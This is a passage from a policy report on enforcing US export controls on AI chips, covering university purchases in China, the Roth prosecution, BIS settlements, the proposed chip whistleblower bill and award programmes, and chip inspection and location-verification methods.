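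Bloomberg found no sign that the universities were seeking large numbers of chips, and many wanted just one eight-chip server. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, called this "research lab-scale". He said one such server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download, for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. He thought the work would go much faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that it would be "silly" to think that China's military relied on a few dozen second-hand chips, because China had more than enough of its own.

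China's armed forces almost certainly don't depend on university purchases, but a single laboratory can still do useful military work with one server. The records rarely establish what a particular laboratory did. Simulations of structures and fluids are basic to missile design, but civil engineers run them too, and a management school is unlikely to be developing weapons.

Such purchases are hard to judge from outside, as C4ADS's examples show. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Another example is networking equipment for a medical AI system at Peking University, which C4ADS describes as having indirect ties to the defence industry. At Minzu University of China, C4ADS is concerned about a facial recognition server for smart classrooms, because the Chinese state has used the technology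 to monitor ethnic minorities. C4ADS doesn't specify a chip for that server. It argues that universities use their academic status to justify imports and obscure their military ties, which is plausible for the Seven Sons but much less certain for a hospital.

### Leverage over suppliers

BIS has few ways left to put pressure on a university it has blacklisted. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List for 25 years and can hardly expect a licence for an advanced chip. It has no American export privileges to lose and, like the university in the Cadence case, is beyond the reach of a fine. Unlisted buyers such as Shenzhen University have more to lose, because a listing would make everything else they import from the United States harder to obtain.

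Any further pressure has to target the companies between Nvidia and the university, and it works best on those that want to keep doing business with American firms. The Wire China reviewed procurement records and found that since 2022 at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won contracts to supply institutions blacklisted for military ties, including five of the Seven Sons. The records did not show that every contract included Nvidia products. Nvidia could make partners choose between their partnership and such customers, and losing the partnership would probably matter to an established distributor.

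Shaanxi Bosuan is a harder target. A little-known retailer may buy from another retailer and have no contact with Nvidia. If BIS added Shaanxi Bosuan to the Entity List, its owner could set up another company. C4ADS noted that Unigroup Guoxin, which supplied the four A100s to the communications academy, was not an authorised Nvidia distributor either.

C4ADS recommends stricter checks on intermediaries and closer work with governments in Southeast Asia. These measures apply before a chip enters China, at a stage when a company may still have assets and licences to lose. They would do little about chips already in the country. Daniel Gerkin, an export lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters in 2024 that the American government would find it hard to bring a case against a manufacturer that had checked its customers properly.

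### The professor who went to prison

The best-known export case at an American university concerned data about drones. The defendant was John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. According to *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012), he was then the only professor or university administrator ever charged under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military goods and is separate from the EAR.

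Roth was an expert on plasma actuators, electrical devices that control the flow of air over a wing. In 2005 the US Air Force awarded a contract worth about $750,000 to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company, to develop actuators for a drone. The company gave Roth and the university a subcontract worth $73,000 a year. The Air Force barred foreign nationals from the project, but Roth assigned part of it to Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student. Dai was supposed to do basic research while an American student, Truman Bonds, handled the restricted data. But by July 2005 Bonds was sending Dai his weekly reports.

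The violation surfaced because Roth wanted an Iranian student to take over when Dai graduated. The company refused, and on 5 May 2006 Roth complained to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. She learned from him that Dai had worked on the project for a year without a licence. According to *Government's Trial Brief*, by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, Witherspoon emailed Roth on 8 May that the contract was export-controlled and warned him not to disclose anything about it on an upcoming trip to China, and three days later she told him she had checked with the State Department.

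Roth went to China with project files on paper, a laptop and a flash drive. The university reported its concerns to the FBI, customs and the State Department. When Roth landed in Detroit on 26 May, customs officers found one of Dai's weekly reports among his papers, and a copy of Witherspoon's email.

That email was valuable evidence because a conviction required proof that Roth had acted wilfully. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud, and the trial judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth appealed, arguing that wilfulness required him to know that the items were on the official list of military goods. The federal appeals court held in *USA v. John Roth, et al* (Martin, 2011) that it was enough to know that the conduct was unlawful. The fraud count was for depriving the University of Tennessee of his honest services (Department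 of Justice, *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*), so the university was legally a victim.

Daniel Sherman, Roth's former student and a founder of the company, received a 14-month sentence despite testifying for the prosecution. The company pleaded guilty to ten counts after seeking bankruptcy protection. Prosecutors did not charge the university, because it had neither known of nor condoned Roth's actions and had reported them once it found out.

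The Roth case involved no AI chips, but similar conduct could occur in an AI laboratory. Kidwell's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* reports that the case produced the first conviction for a deemed export, a category that applied because much of the illegal sharing took place in Tennessee. Taking the files on Roth's laptop and flash drive to China was also an export, even though nobody opened them there. An engineer who travels to Shanghai with a chip company's confidential design files on a laptop could make the same mistake.

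Roth's employer gave prosecutors the initial report and the best evidence that he knew what he was doing, but someone working alone has no employer to provide either.

### Three settlements with BIS

BIS has been lenient with universities that broke the civilian rules. In 2007 the University of Massachusetts at Lowell sent an atmospheric testing device, antennae and cables to Pakistan's space agency for joint research. BIS's *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell* values the equipment at $204,350. It was not on the control list, so the university could have sent it to most Pakistani buyers without a licence. But the university needed one for the space agency, which had been on the Entity List since 1998.

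The maximum penalty for each shipment was $250,000 or twice the shipment's value, whichever was greater, for a total of about $634,000 for the two. In 2013 BIS imposed a $100,000 penalty but suspended all of it for two years, after which BIS would waive it if the university committed no further violation. Burns (2013) concludes in *UMass Lowell Fined For Entity List Violations* that BIS would almost certainly have granted a licence if the university had asked for one. The settlement papers don't state how the violation was discovered, but Burns (2013) told research universities in *June 2013 COGR Meeting Thursday Afternoon Presentation* that the university had probably disclosed it.

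The Lowell case is directly relevant to AI hardware because the licence requirement depended on the recipient, not the goods. An American professor needs a licence to send a modest graphics card to Northwestern Polytechnical, but not to send the same card to an ordinary university in China. Cadence broke the same kind of restriction by selling to a blacklisted military university, though its employees hid the customer's identity.

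Princeton University exported strains of an animal pathogen 37 times between 2013 and 2018 without the required licences. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton fined $54,000 for prohibited export of animal pathogens*, the university discovered this in 2018 during a training session on export rules and reported itself. The samples were worth about $27,000 in total and went to 15 countries, including Belgium, Canada and France. BIS's *Order Relating to Princeton University* imposed a $54,000 fine, about twice their value, and required one external audit, one internal audit and two progress reports. If Princeton failed to pay the fine or complete the audits and reports, BIS could bar it for a year from exporting anything subject to the EAR.

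Indiana University paid nothing. It had sent genetically modified fruit flies to research centres in 16 countries without licences. The flies carried genetic material for part of ricin, a controlled poison, but posed no danger to the public. BIS (2024) counted 42 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $364,992, so the theoretical limit was

42 × $364,992 ≈ $15.3 million.

The settlement with BIS required the university to train staff and give two presentations to other institutions. It also included a ban on exporting certain items, which BIS suspended for a year. BIS gave the university credit for disclosing the violation itself and cooperating.

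A university that sent H100s to a partner in China could not count on the same treatment. The Princeton and Indiana shipments had little value and mostly served ordinary science, and Princeton thought BIS would have licensed most or all of its exports. BIS would probably have refused a licence for H100s to China before 2026, and would probably still refuse one for a blacklisted university. Disclosing the violation voluntarily would help, but BIS might treat it as far more serious than Indiana's shipments of fruit flies.

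### Compliance offices and open campuses

Large American universities employ export control officers who read research contracts, check foreign partners against government lists and apply for licences. These officers also train researchers. The Princeton and Tennessee cases show how much compliance depends on researchers recognising a problem and talking to the right office.

BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) reviews what universities had reported to it over ten years:

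| Type of violation | Self-disclosures |
|---|---|
| Biological agents, chemicals and toxins | At least 12 |
| Exports to organisations on the Entity List | At least 9 |
| Controlled technology shared with foreign nationals | At least 9 |
| Missing export filings and undervalued goods | 6 |
| Poor record-keeping | 3 |
| Misuse of the exception for temporary exports | 2 |

These add up to at least 41 disclosures, or about four a year, if no report appears under two headings. BIS mentions electronics and information systems among the technology that universities shared, but no AI chips. It attributes most violations to ignorance or confusion. Some universities checked a customer's name against government lists when an order came in but not again before shipping, when the lists could have changed. Others checked the buyer but not the final user. One university misused the temporary exception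 when somebody carried infrared cameras abroad by hand. A researcher might take a graphics card to a conference in the same way.

The four reports a year from all American universities cover only violations that a university found and chose to disclose, so they could mean that universities seldom break the rules or that they seldom notice when they do. Golden writes that the government depends on universities to disclose violations and usually only warns those that do. This encourages honesty, but gives officials little independent knowledge of what happens on campus. BIS began an outreach programme for universities in 2022. By August 2024 it had approached only a little over 20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024).

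Compliance offices can also miss export restrictions in documents they review. A Tennessee official reviewed Roth's subcontract and overlooked the restrictions, although the signature page cited them. AI chips are even easier to miss. A university that buys a cluster from an American dealer exports nothing, so the purchasing department has no obvious reason to consult the export office. The risk may come years later, when the university sells the old servers as surplus or a researcher takes a card abroad. By then the university may see the equipment as scrap, though an A100 from 2020 still sells for over $11,000 in China.

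Individual employees can bypass the university office entirely. In a talk to universities, the Office of Export Enforcement (2025), BIS's investigative arm, described a case in which agents searched two homes and recovered shipments on their way out of the country. A salesman and a university employee lost their jobs, and three people had pleaded guilty by the time of the talk.

Research money gives the government more leverage over universities. Grants and contracts can carry export restrictions, as the Air Force's did, and a university that ignores them risks later funding. A scheme that earns one laboratory a few hundred thousand dollars makes no sense for an institution with a large federal research budget, though it might still tempt a member of staff.

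Stricter control has drawbacks for research. The University of Notre Dame's centre for flow physics, where six of the eight projects were export-controlled in 2012, turned away applicants from prohibited countries. Its director said that getting approval for students from the Middle East, or keeping them to basic research, was "just too difficult". Roth called the export rules a "deadly threat to free scholarly inquiry" and believed that foreign students made his laboratory stronger. His case is a poor example of overreach, since he had signed a contract acknowledging the restrictions. But the objection is stronger for AI, where much of the work is unclassified, many researchers are foreign and a cluster may serve hundreds of people on unrelated projects. A university that kept Chinese students away from its chips to be safe would go well beyond what the deemed export rules require.

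### A foreign university that needs a licence

No public enforcement case appears to concern an AI cluster at an American university. The closest parallel abroad involves King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, whose supercomputer raised export questions before the chips arrived.

The machine, Shaheen III, has 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class processor with a conventional one. It is roughly equal to 2,800 H100s, or 50 times as many chips as C4ADS found in its sample of Chinese academic purchases. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) reports that Shaheen III ranked 18th in the world in November 2025.

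Tom's Hardware's *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* reported that American officials worried Chinese companies might use chips in Middle Eastern data centres. KAUST's new president, Edward Byrne, said the university would cut its ties with China if they put its access to American chips at risk, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

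KAUST took ownership of the chips from the American manufacturer HPE in October 2025, about two years after it launched the machine's conventional processors. Licensing delays may explain some of the gap. KAUST says the transfer fully complied with the conditions of its BIS licence. Ammon News' *KAUST Unveils ‘Shaheen III,’ the Most Powerful Supercomputer in Middle East* reported that the chips would start work in early 2026.

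The United States could not easily fine KAUST or subpoena its records. It could still influence the university because KAUST wanted a large, visible machine that only an authorised supplier could deliver and maintain, and KAUST would probably want another later. A university that needs only two or eight chips can do without the authorised supplier, so American officials lose most of this influence.

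### Disclosure in America, publication in China

American and Chinese universities both produce records of what they do, but with very different consequences. Princeton disclosed $27,000 worth of samples to BIS and accepted a fine, two audits and two years of reporting. Northwestern Polytechnical posted a $123,000 purchase of restricted chips on its website, but BIS had no direct penalty left to impose on it.

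American universities disclose violations because BIS can fine them and restrict their future exports, and because disclosure usually reduces the penalty. BIS collected $54,000 in fines across the three settlements, less than Northwestern Polytechnical paid for one H200. The audits, the training and the threat of losing export privileges probably matter more to these universities than the fines.

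Enforcement affects a blacklisted Chinese university only through its suppliers, which charge more, take longer to deliver or cancel orders. The university's procurement records often name the retailer, the model and the date, which gives investigators a place to start. To find out who sold the chips to that retailer, they need serial numbers, shipping papers or an insider willing to talk.

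## What insider reporting can and cannot reveal

An insider can provide details that a Chinese procurement notice leaves out, such as where the retailer got the chips and what each firm wrote on the paperwork. Grunewald (2025) explains in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that neither BIS nor the exporting companies fully know where chips end up or who owns them. When he wrote, BIS had one export control officer to investigate violations and inspect sites across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

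Technicians who work in a data centre every day can notice things that an officer visiting for an afternoon may miss. In the Supermicro case, replica servers may have misled inspectors, but the people who removed the real servers would almost certainly have known about the swap. Insiders can also give evidence of what their colleagues intended. However, the insiders who know most may be taking part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege Supermicro staff did.

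### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in April 2025 that would have BIS pay for information about export violations. They modelled it on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed in May 2026, allows any individual to report, including people who are not US citizens. It excludes federal employees doing their jobs and individuals on three government blacklists, including the Entity List. A student at Northwestern Polytechnical University could therefore qualify, because the Entity List names the university and not its students. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the Commerce Department.

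People can report through a secure website or anonymously, although the department may require a name before it pays an award. Officials have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation. They must keep whistleblowers' identities confidential unless the law requires them to reveal them to a defendant in a public proceeding. They can also share identities with foreign police, on whatever confidentiality terms the Commerce Secretary considers appropriate. This might worry someone reporting a well-connected local firm.

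Employers may not dismiss, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for a lawful report. An employee who faces such retaliation can sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

An award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the fine the government collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Compliance and audit staff generally can't collect awards for what they learn in those jobs. They become eligible if they report the problem internally and wait 120 days, or if they reasonably believe the organisation is obstructing an investigation or that serious financial harm will follow.

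The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added the programme to the annual defence bill, is worded differently on several points that matter for small holders.

| Point | Senate text, May 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay | The Secretary "may" pay an award | The Secretary "shall" pay an award |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
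| Information that Commerce already has | Does not qualify | Qualifies if the whistleblower was its original source |
| People who report only to their employer | Protection unclear | Protected |
| Money kept in the fund each year | Enough for estimated outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The Senate text leaves it unclear whether someone who reports only to an employer is protected. Its protections cover such reports, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Secretary. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court read a similar definition in the SEC's whistleblower law narrowly and denied protection to an employee who had complained only to his company. A laboratory technician who tells only the university's export office could also be unprotected.

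Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) limits the fund to fines from cases that a whistleblower's information started or made possible. Grunewald expected BIS's existing penalties to get the programme running within a year or two, but most of that money would not go into the fund under these terms. Cadence's $95 million penalty, for example, would have contributed nothing unless a whistleblower's information had led to the case. The Senate added a clause that makes BIS pay the start-up costs from its ordinary budget.

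The Senate text is circular on criminal fines. It keeps money due to the Crime Victims Fund out of the new fund, and keeps fines due to the new fund out of the Crime Victims Fund. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, supports the bill but thinks the fund may receive only civil penalties. IAPS's *Issue Brief* recommends adding criminal penalties.

### Where the bill stands

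The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. According to the tracking site Congress Docket, the House received it the next day and held it at the desk, which means it was not sent to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April (WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). That version's sponsor, Thomas Kean of New Jersey, submitted the defence-bill amendment in June.

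The whistleblower programme had apparently not become law by early December. A senior House Republican released a defence bill on 8 December, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in it, covering congressional power over chip exports, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment. Lawmakers had been planning to attach the same three since at least July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). None of them is the whistleblower bill, but the programme could still appear elsewhere in the defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long. If the programme does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

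### Channels that already exist

Anyone can send BIS a tip, but BIS has no award programme of its own. It has encouraged people to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that combats money laundering. Congress set up FinCEN's whistleblower programme in 2020 and extended it to sanctions in 2022. Awards are 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, which must exceed $1 million.

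FinCEN's programme covers only some export violations. IAPS explains that the Treasury or the Justice Department must take action, so a civil penalty from BIS alone does not count. The case also needs a clear link to money laundering or sanctions evasion. A tip about Janford Realtor might have qualified, since prosecutors charged the defendants with conspiracy to launder money, but a tip about a researcher who sent a server to a colleague in Beijing probably would not.

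In August 2024 the Justice Department's Criminal Division began a three-year pilot programme that pays for tips about corporate crime. If the forfeiture exceeds $1 million, a tipster can receive up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million in forfeited proceeds and up to 5 per cent of the next $400 million. In May 2025 the division added sanctions offences and customs fraud to the crimes covered, but did not name export-control offences, so a tip about chips would have to qualify under another category.

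Some prosecutors offer leniency instead of money. Under a pilot that the US attorney's office in Manhattan announced in January 2024, a person who took part in certain non-violent crimes can avoid prosecution by disclosing them first and cooperating. The pilot mainly concerns fraud and corruption. It excludes chief executives and chief financial officers, so neither partner in a two-person company would qualify if each held one of those posts.

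### Evidence from other award programmes

The SEC's programme has paid large awards. In one case, insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, had used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million to settle in 2016, and in 2018 the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, 20 per cent of the settlement.

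By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion in total. Because each award is 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, Grunewald calculates that the programme had contributed to penalties of between

$2.2 billion ÷ 0.3 ≈ $7 billion and $2.2 billion ÷ 0.1 = $22 billion.

IAPS gives a lower figure of more than $6 billion over the past decade. Neither figure measures how much the programme added, since the SEC might have discovered some of these violations anyway.

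Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds overall, with a share of 41 per cent in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care fraud often cheats the government, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue over such fraud and keep part of the money recovered. The difference suggests that awards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care may differ from other industries in other ways.

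Stronger financial incentives seem to bring in more whistleblower reports without lowering their quality. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If higher awards mainly attracted speculative claims, both shares should have fallen.

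The SEC began offering whistleblower awards in 2011, but some companies already faced similar awards under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared these companies with those newly exposed to awards. They estimated that, after 2011, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The estimate is indirect because researchers cannot observe undetected fraud.

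The evidence comes from organisations that have staff and can pay penalties, many of them large public companies. It gives reasonable grounds to expect awards for insiders to work at a server builder or a large distributor. None of the studies tested awards at a company with a single owner and no money.

### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

One of the largest known export violations came to light without an insider. TechInsights, a research firm that takes electronic products apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found that TSMC appeared to have made the die, the silicon that holds the circuits. Huawei was on the Entity List, and American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for it. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported it to the American authorities.

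By then TSMC had made more than 2.9 million dies that reached Huawei through front companies, according to IAPS. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips before allowing for faulty ones. IAPS estimates that Huawei could make more than a million 910Cs, far more than Chinese factories could have supplied at the time.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied having done business with Huawei. TSMC's engineers could have worked on the order without knowing who would receive the chips. The people most likely to know worked at the front companies and Huawei, and they had little reason to tell the United States.

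Taking a chip apart worked because the silicon showed which factory had made it. The same method would not identify who smuggled an Nvidia chip, because an H100 in Shenzhen is physically the same whether it came in a student's suitcase or through a fake property company.

IAPS suggests that TechInsights' discovery could have earned a $300 million award, 30 per cent of the $1 billion penalty that TSMC reportedly faced. But the Senate bill might have paid nothing, because a whistleblower must be an individual or a group of individuals, and TechInsights is a company. To qualify, its analysts would have had to report the discovery to the Commerce Department themselves, before TSMC did.

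### Three awards

The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Suppose that a solvent server builder diverts $100 million worth of chips in one transaction. The maximum civil penalty is twice that, $200 million, and the whistleblower's award is between

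0.1 × $200 million = $20 million and 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million.

BIS may settle for much less. Bosch's fine was $36.2 million on sales of more than $70 million, and an award based on it would have been $3.6 million to $10.9 million. The chance of success also matters. An engineer who earns $150,000 a year could lose about $3 million in earnings over 20 years if she never works in the industry again. A one-in-ten chance of $20 million is worth $2 million on average, less than she could lose, while the same chance of $60 million is worth $6 million. Grunewald warns that long waits have weakened other award programmes, since few people will risk a career for a payment that might take ten years.

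If a shell company with no assets diverts the same chips, BIS can still impose a $200 million fine, but it collects nothing, so an insider entitled to 30 per cent of the amount collected receives nothing.

The government might seize the chips or the cash, and in the Hao Global investigation it seized more than $50 million worth. The Senate text lists forfeiture among the outcomes the programme is meant to reward, but its award clause covers only fines and sets the payment as a percentage of the fine collected. If Congress applied the same percentages to forfeited property, a tip that led to that seizure would earn $5 million to $15 million. This change would encourage more reporting on shell companies than offering a higher percentage of fines they can't pay.

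In the third case, Princeton settled for $54,000. An award would be $5,400 to $16,200 under the Senate text. It would be zero under the House text because the fine is below that text's $1 million minimum.

| Case | Fine collected | Award, Senate text | Award, House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million diversion by a solvent firm | $200 million | $20 million to $60 million | $20 million to $60 million |
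| Same diversion by an empty shell company | None | None | None |
| Princeton | $54,000 | $5,400 to $16,200 | None |
| University of Massachusetts at Lowell | None; BIS suspended it | None | None |

The penalty for a fairly small university shipment could in theory exceed the House minimum. Fifteen H100s cost $510,000 at their release price, so the maximum penalty, twice that amount, would be $1.02 million. But BIS would have to impose the maximum, and the penalties in its three best-known university settlements were far below it.

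### Who the insider is

Awards can only persuade people who know about a violation. Suppose that k people know and that each has a chance q of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If 30 insiders know of a violation and each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 60 per cent. An award that doubles each person's chance to 6 per cent raises the total to 84 per cent. With one insider, the same award raises it only from 3 to 6 per cent, and with none it stays at zero. These numbers are hypothetical and treat each person's decision as independent, although colleagues influence one another. Still, far more people are likely to know of a violation on a campus than of one in a private home.

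Many people on a campus could notice a violation. The administrator of a computing cluster can see who logs in and from where, purchasing staff know what a department bought, and doctoral students know what their professor takes abroad. But they may not realise when what they see is illegal. In the Roth case, the export control officer learned of the violation from Roth himself, not from the students who had worked with the data.

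Students also depend on their professors for references and funding, and foreign students need to stay enrolled to keep their visas. The bill's protections apply to employers and its remedies are mostly about jobs, so a student on a fellowship might get little from them. The export control officer who reported Roth was a compliance employee, so she would normally have had to wait 120 days for an award, but Roth was leaving for China within weeks.

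Whistleblowers can earn large rewards for reporting universities when federal grants are involved. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used falsified research data to win and keep grants. Joseph Thomas, a former Duke laboratory analyst who had sued under the False Claims Act, received $33.75 million, or 30 per cent of the settlement. A university that made false statements about export compliance to obtain a grant might face a similar suit, but an undeclared shipment of two graphics cards would not by itself be grounds for one.

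Many people at a blacklisted Chinese university may know about a restricted purchase, but anyone who passed the details to an American agency could be prosecuted for espionage in China. A whistleblower award would also depend on someone paying a fine, and neither the university nor its retailer is likely to do so.

In a reseller with two partners, both insiders probably took part in any violation. Suppose they own equal shares of a company with $500,000 in the bank. If one reports and the government takes all of it as a fine, that partner loses $250,000 and receives an award of at most $150,000. He may also have confessed to a crime, and the Senate text gives him no immunity. Anonymity would not help, because the other partner would know who reported him. An offer not to prosecute the first partner who talks would probably be more persuasive than an award.

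Outsiders who deal with a small reseller may be better placed to report it because they are not risking their own money and probably work for somebody else. A warehouse worker might notice new labels on server boxes, and a bank clerk might wonder why an estate agency receives millions of dollars from China. The anonymous tip that started Singapore's server fraud case shows that people come forward even without a known award.

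In a household, the insider is a spouse, a flatmate or a friend. The maximum fine for illegally exporting one gaming card is $374,474, so the Senate text allows an award of up to about $112,000 in theory. But BIS would probably seek far less from a first offender, and a wife who reported her husband would be paying part of the fine from the family's savings. The House minimum would rule out any award. Protection from retaliation doesn't help someone who mainly fears the person they live with. A man who lives alone, buys a card online and takes it abroad in his luggage may have no insider at all.

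### Objections to paying for tips

Large awards might attract false or exaggerated reports. The Senate text requires anyone seeking an award to submit the information under penalty of perjury. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), the version first introduced, did not include this requirement. BIS could also bar people who repeatedly file reports that are not credible. These safeguards should reduce lies, but BIS would still have to sort the reports. The SEC received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and two people filed more than 14,000 of them.

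BIS told Congress that it already had more leads than it could handle. IAPS responds that BIS's budget has grown and that insiders provide better leads, with documents and context. The claim about better leads is plausible for a distributor's sales manager who sends copies of two sets of invoices, but less so for a neighbour who has seen a delivery of computer parts. The 60-day deadline would apply to both reports.

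Grunewald points out that staging a violation to collect the award would normally lose money. Conspirators who paid a $10 million fine to earn an award of $1 million to $3 million would be at least $7 million worse off. Using a shell company that never pays the fine would not help, because an uncollected fine produces no award. An employee could profit by secretly causing an employer to break the rules, but Grunewald found no example of this in other successful programmes.

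Companies also worry that employees will go straight to the government. According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in the 2021 fiscal year had first tried to report internally. However, the SEC can still give these people an award if their company then reports itself. The Senate bill has no such provision and excludes information that the Commerce Department already has, so an employee who warns the compliance office could lose the award if the company then discloses the violation. The House wording largely fixes this by accepting information if the whistleblower was its original source.

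IAPS is also concerned that BIS officials would have a reason to seek larger fines, because both versions of the bill let BIS spend leftover money from the fund on general enforcement. IAPS would limit the fund to awards and the costs of running the programme.

Grunewald acknowledges that foreign violators are the hardest problem. BIS would need the local government's help to collect a fine from a small reseller in Singapore or Malaysia, so an employee there has little financial reason to report. But Grunewald argues that many of the firms involved, such as TSMC, are large or have assets and customers in the United States.

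His reply is a good argument for having the programme, but it also means that awards work best against firms that already have the most to lose. Awards could still help indirectly with the rest. For example, an employee of a Malaysian reseller might know that a salesman at an American server builder helped to invent the end user, and the builder can afford a fine. But if the supplier was honestly deceived, as Lenovo says it was by Hao Global, there may be no violator able to pay one.

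## Inspections and location checks on the chips themselves

Inspectors can discover that a chip is missing even if no insider comes forward and the holder is dishonest, though they usually need the holder to unlock a door or leave a machine running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. Some examine the chips, while others examine the buyer or the paperwork.

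### Ten methods and their ratings

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
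| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced know-your-customer check | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of a seller's customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of rented computing | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

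These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements. "High" means that a method is hard to evade for three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, businesses that buy through shell companies, and brokers who resell to forbidden buyers. A blacklisted university would probably fall into the first group. A student with a gaming card fits none of the three, so the ratings are a poor guide to how well the methods would work on such a student.

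In an on-site inspection, an official or auditor compares the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. The inspector therefore needs to know which chips should be there. BIS requires inventory logs from data centres that it has approved in advance, but its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require them. The Supermicro indictment describes replica servers being shown to inspectors, and Avellar and Grunewald have since recommended testing that the machines work. A stronger check would use a running chip's secret key to identify it. Visits are expensive, and BIS has few officers to make them.

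Inspecting by video is cheaper than sending an inspector. International nuclear inspectors already use fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings. Alternatively, a staff member could carry a camera around the building while a remote auditor gives directions. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor would ask the staff member to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

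For a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If the chip arrives on time, it was probably in the country, though not necessarily at the declared address. Data centres already remove chips to replace faulty ones. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, replaced roughly five of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year, or about 0.45 per cent. The scheme would need secure storage and trained staff at embassies, and a register of who owns each chip.

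Random sampling catches large diversions more easily than small ones. Suppose that BIS requests 1 per cent of registered chips each year. An owner who has secretly sold 100 chips has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

chance that BIS will ask for at least one of them that year. Someone who has sold a single card has a 1 per cent chance.

Researchers disagree about how well return requests work. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed signals to the chip over mail-in and video inspections. It favours site visits for following up suspicious signal results.

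The customer checks apply mainly before a sale. Enhanced checks would have sellers look harder for hidden links between a buyer and listed organisations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing these checks for customers who buy more than a certain number of chips in a year, which would leave out most private buyers. Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business is even weaker, because a university teaches so many subjects that almost any use of a chip would look plausible.

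Audits of rented computing use the cloud company's logs to estimate how much work each customer did. The auditor multiplies the chip's peak speed by the share of it in use, the running time and the number of chips. For eight H100s working at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed for 30 days, the total is

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds × 8 ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations.

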